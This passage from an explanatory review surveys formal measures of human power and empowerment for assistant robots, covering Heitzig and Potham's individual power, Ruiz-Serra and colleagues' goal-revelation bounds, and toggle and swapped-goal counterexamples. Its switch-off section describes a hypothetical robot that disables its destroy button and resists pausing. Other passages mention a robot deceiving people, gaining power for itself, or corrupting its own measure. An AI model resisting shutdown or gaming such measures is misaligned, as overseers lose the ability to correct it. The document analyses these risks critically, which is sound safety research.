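*Individual power* combines these capabilities over all the candidate goals:

IP(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can reliably attain whichever of k goals they choose scores log₂ k bits on this measure, the same as their empowerment. The two measures differ when results are unreliable or people lack knowledge. The table shows both measures for the keypad machines, with ζ = 2 and each possible result as a goal.

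| Machine | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Working drinks machine | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Vault, and the person knows the key | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Vault, and the person doesn't know the key | 1 bit | −0.36 bits |
| Drinks machine that always gives tea | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Faulty drinks machine | 0 bits | −3 bits |

A person who doesn't know the key would succeed one time in eight if they wanted the vault open and seven times in eight if they wanted it shut. Their individual power is then log₂(1/64 + 49/64).

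Heitzig and Potham's full proposal requires every state to belong to some goal. The person therefore always attains at least one goal, so individual power can't be negative. The table leaves out this requirement, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare individual power with empowerment. They prove that for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with ζ = 1, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. As the vault example shows, individual power can be smaller than empowerment when people make mistakes or don't know what to do.

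They derive the formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet:

- All goals count alike, more capability for any goal means more power, and unreachable goals add nothing. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Power must then depend on a sum Σ f(C), where f is an increasing function.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f convex, so it rises ever more steeply.
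- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher. This makes f a power of C, with an exponent above 1.
- If someone takes part in two unrelated activities, and each goal combines one goal from each, their power is the sum of their power in the two. The capabilities multiply, so the formula needs a logarithm.

The condition about moving capability is the most questionable. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals has −1 bit, while someone who is certain to attain one and can never attain the other has 0. The second score is higher, but a person who wanted the unattainable goal would be worse off. A robot could also raise individual power by 3 bits by making the faulty drinks machine give only tea, although the person would still have no control over it.

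### A robot that protects the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine individual power across people with

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × IP)

where the sum runs over people and ξ > 0 sets how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2, while one with 5 bits and one with 1 give only 0.91. A plain sum would rank the two cases equally. With ξ = 3, taking one person's last bit can't be made up for by any gain to seven others who have 1 bit each. In principle, this also protects the bystanders whom Yang and colleagues' assistants disempowered.

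The robot's long-term objective in its current state is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Pₜ is the value of P after t steps, and γᵣ discounts the future. Raising η makes the robot prefer steadier power over time, and raising ρ makes it prefer more certain power. The robot picks each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects from the action, so it doesn't always pick the action with the highest Q. An action with one extra bit of Q is twice as likely to be picked when β = 1 and about a thousand times as likely when β = 10. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because the model may be wrong and the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

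They work out what such a robot would do in several small examples. One concerns the number of options. A robot that maximises empowerment would offer as many as possible, but people choose worse from a longer menu. If β_h measures how reliably the person chooses, the best number of options is about

k = (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, the menu has 19 options. Heitzig and Potham describe this as large but not overwhelming, but in their model the person would get the option they wanted only 53% of the time. A larger ζ gives a shorter menu and fewer mistakes.

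In another example, a person orders the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. With a 1% discount for each step, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once and starts again when the answers differ. Asking for a second confirmation lowers capability slightly, because the delay and the extra chances for error outweigh the gain in accuracy. The robot would also make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

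The example about switching the robot off is less reassuring. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables its destroy button unless the chance of anyone pressing it is negligible. It leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press the button less than about once in eleven steps. Heitzig and Potham say this isn't clearly undesirable, since the robot resists only when resisting increases human power by the robot's own measure. But people need a destroy button most when that measure, or the robot's model of the world, is wrong.

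They also expect, from informal argument, that the robot would follow helpful social norms and usually share resources equally. It might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make cooperation harder, and it might gain more power for itself than for people. An earlier paper on the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also listed these risks and included a learning experiment in a gridworld. Nobody has yet shown how the objective works in large environments with real people.

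### From attained goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a relationship between individual power and empowerment. In their set-up, a person has one of N equally likely goals and pursues it for a fixed number of steps. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and the events that follow. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happened, and it can't exceed log₂ N.

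They also use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the person's actions, and Sₜ is the state after action t, it is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next state when the earlier states are already known. Suppose someone watches coin flips and writes down each result. The notes and the flips have high mutual information, but the directed information from the notes to the flips is 0, because each note comes after its flip and doesn't affect later flips.

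The main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

floor B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here means the closed-loop version, which is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce. It covers the whole course of events, not just the final state.

Directed information can't exceed empowerment. Empowerment is the maximum directed information over all the ways the person could act, and their actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, is one of those ways.

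**Goal revelation can't exceed directed information.** The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions put into them. The gap between the two quantities is

directed information − goal revelation = I(A → S | G)

where G is the goal. The right-hand side is the influence that comes from randomness in the person's behaviour, such as exploration or hesitation. It is 0 if the goal and past events fully determine every action.

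**The floor can't exceed goal revelation.** Suppose an observer guesses the person's goal by checking which goal events have fulfilled. If people usually attain what they pursue, these guesses are usually right, so events must carry information about the goal. *Fano's inequality* makes this exact. If the observer guesses wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty about the goal is at most

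h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

The observer is right with probability at least 2^IP/N, which limits e. The lower bound B is log₂ N minus the largest possible remaining uncertainty. With two goals, a 90% chance of attaining each, and ζ = 1, B is 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

This argument requires that no course of events fulfils more than one goal, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first goal reached. Greater individual power then raises the guaranteed minimum of revelation, and therefore of empowerment. The inequalities do not guarantee that greater revelation or empowerment brings greater individual power.

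### Seven toggles and four rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show that high empowerment can be useless. A person is in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven toggle switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms and has three steps to get there. A robot can either let the toggles work and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the toggles.

If the toggles work, the person can flip any one of the seven at each step or leave them alone. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall, which gives only 13 courses of events.

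| | Toggles work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock them in the hall with the toggles. Adding toggles or steps can make the robot's preference for the toggles arbitrarily large.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the same problem affects the measures that existing assistants use. The assistant in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) maximises the number of states another agent can reach. In three steps the person can produce 64 patterns on the board but can end up in only five places, so this assistant would also choose the toggles. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) counts the distinct final states in a sample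 of simulated futures, which favours the toggles for the same reason. For continuous worlds it uses the variance of the final states instead, which could favour either option, depending on the units used to record positions and switches.

The argument is weaker against effective empowerment, the measure Myers and colleagues use in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), because it depends on what people actually do. When the doors are locked, a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying the door and ignores the toggles, so their effective empowerment is 0. With working doors, it is up to 2 bits across people with different goals. An assistant that learned from such people would open the doors. But if people who were locked in started playing with the toggles, the toggles could score higher again.

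Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and people's average reward, but they assume that rewards are spread evenly over all states. Under that assumption, the patterns on the board would matter as much as the rooms. The proof doesn't cover people who care about only a few of the differences they can make.

The problem is milder in the coding assistant by Ellis and colleagues, since stopping at an arbitrary variable name wastes a little of the programmer's time but doesn't limit what they can write.

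Whether the toggles matter in practice depends on how many irrelevant things a person can control. Du and colleagues tested their assistant on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre. When the assistant maximised the person's empowerment, the person was freed and reached their goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, and treated every cell as a possible goal, succeeded in only 50%. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clue. With only two possible goals, including the right one, the inferring assistant always succeeded and needed fewer steps. Empowerment worked well here because the person mainly controlled their own position, and any position could have been the goal. In a house or on a computer, a person can change many more things that nobody cares about.

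### Two swapped goals

Goal revelation counts the toggles only if people use them to pursue their goals, but maximising it has another flaw. Suppose a person is equally likely to want A or B, and an interface gives them what they want 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in the same way whichever they wanted. An observer learns the goal completely in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

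Suppose someone now swaps the connections, so that pursuing A leads to B and pursuing B leads to A. The observer can still work out the goal just as often, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment is also unchanged, as it was for the lamp switch that misfires every time. But the person's success rate falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

The example assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button. The harm lasts until they find out, which could take seconds for a lamp and years for a pension fund. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Reddy and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2022, when they found that shuffling the keys of an interface leaves the information between commands and results unchanged. To fix this, Reddy and colleagues rewarded commands that depend clearly on the situation,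 assuming that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface. Attainment capability doesn't need that assumption, but it needs an accurate model of how the person will behave.

### Agreement in random environments

Both examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In each state, a person could take one of eight actions, each with its own random odds of leading to each of five possible results. Every result was a possible goal, and the person always took the best action for their goal.

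The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Five equally likely goals have an entropy of 2.32 bits, so events usually left most of the uncertainty about the goal unresolved. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty came from the randomness of the results. In about a third of the states, two or more goals had the same best action, so no observer could have told those goals apart.

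Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best of an environment's 50 states 57.8% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor agreed 41.8% of the time. Random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these results to a coin flip. The disagreements were also often small, since the state with the highest floor ranked, on average, above about 96% of the others for goal revelation.

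These environments contained no irrelevant toggles and no swapped goals, which makes agreement easier. The results suggest that empowerment is a fair guide when everything a person can influence matters to some goal, but they don't show how often that is true.

### Monitoring a system that people already use

The floor B depends on how well people would do if they pursued goals they may not have, and a record of past interactions can't show this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor, which also works when goals overlap. It uses p, the rate at which people attain the goal they pursue, and q, the rate at which events would fulfil a randomly chosen goal:

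goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If people succeed 90% of the time, and a typical session fulfils two of eight possible goals, q is 0.25 and the floor is 1.37 bits. This measure is suggested for monitoring how much power people retain. Training a system to maximise it is discouraged, because that would give the system a reason to corrupt the measurement.

The number needs careful interpretation even when it is used for monitoring. If a system always prevented people from attaining the goal they pursued but still fulfilled two others, p would be 0 and the floor would be 0.42 bits. An operator would therefore have to check whether p was above or below q. It may be simpler to monitor the success rate directly, since the calculation requires it anyway.

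The results also cover only a fixed number of steps, so they don't apply to a goal with no time limit, such as never entering a room. They assume that the person, the robot and the observer can all see the full state of the world, and that the person keeps the same goal throughout. They apply to the robot's model of the person, and to the real person only as far as that model is accurate.

The work is also a preprint, and its authors disclose that the language model Claude drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code under the direction of one of them. They used additional language models to look for errors, and they take full responsibility for the result. The longer proofs and the simulation would benefit more from independent checking than the toggle and swap examples, which are easy to check by hand.

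### Choosing which goals count

Individual power depends on the list of candidate goals, and a poor list can distort it. If a person can make only one kind of tea, "tea" counts as one goal. If the list has 1,024 goals for tea at slightly different temperatures, all attainable, the person's power rises by 10 bits. A robot that maximises this measure and can influence the list would have a reason to add goals that people can already attain, or to leave out goals that it makes unattainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and study it, along with a possible repair, in a companion manuscript. Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that a convenient but inaccurate list could lead to wishful thinking.

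Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, to avoid needing a separate list. In the hall, this would bring back the original problem. Without discounting, a person who can use only the toggles could attain 64 goals in three steps, one for each pattern on the board, and would have 6 bits of individual power, while a person who can use only the doors could attain five goals and would have 2.32 bits. The robot would therefore lock the doors again. To prevent this, the list has to leave out the patterns or give them less weight, so someone still has to judge which differences people care about.
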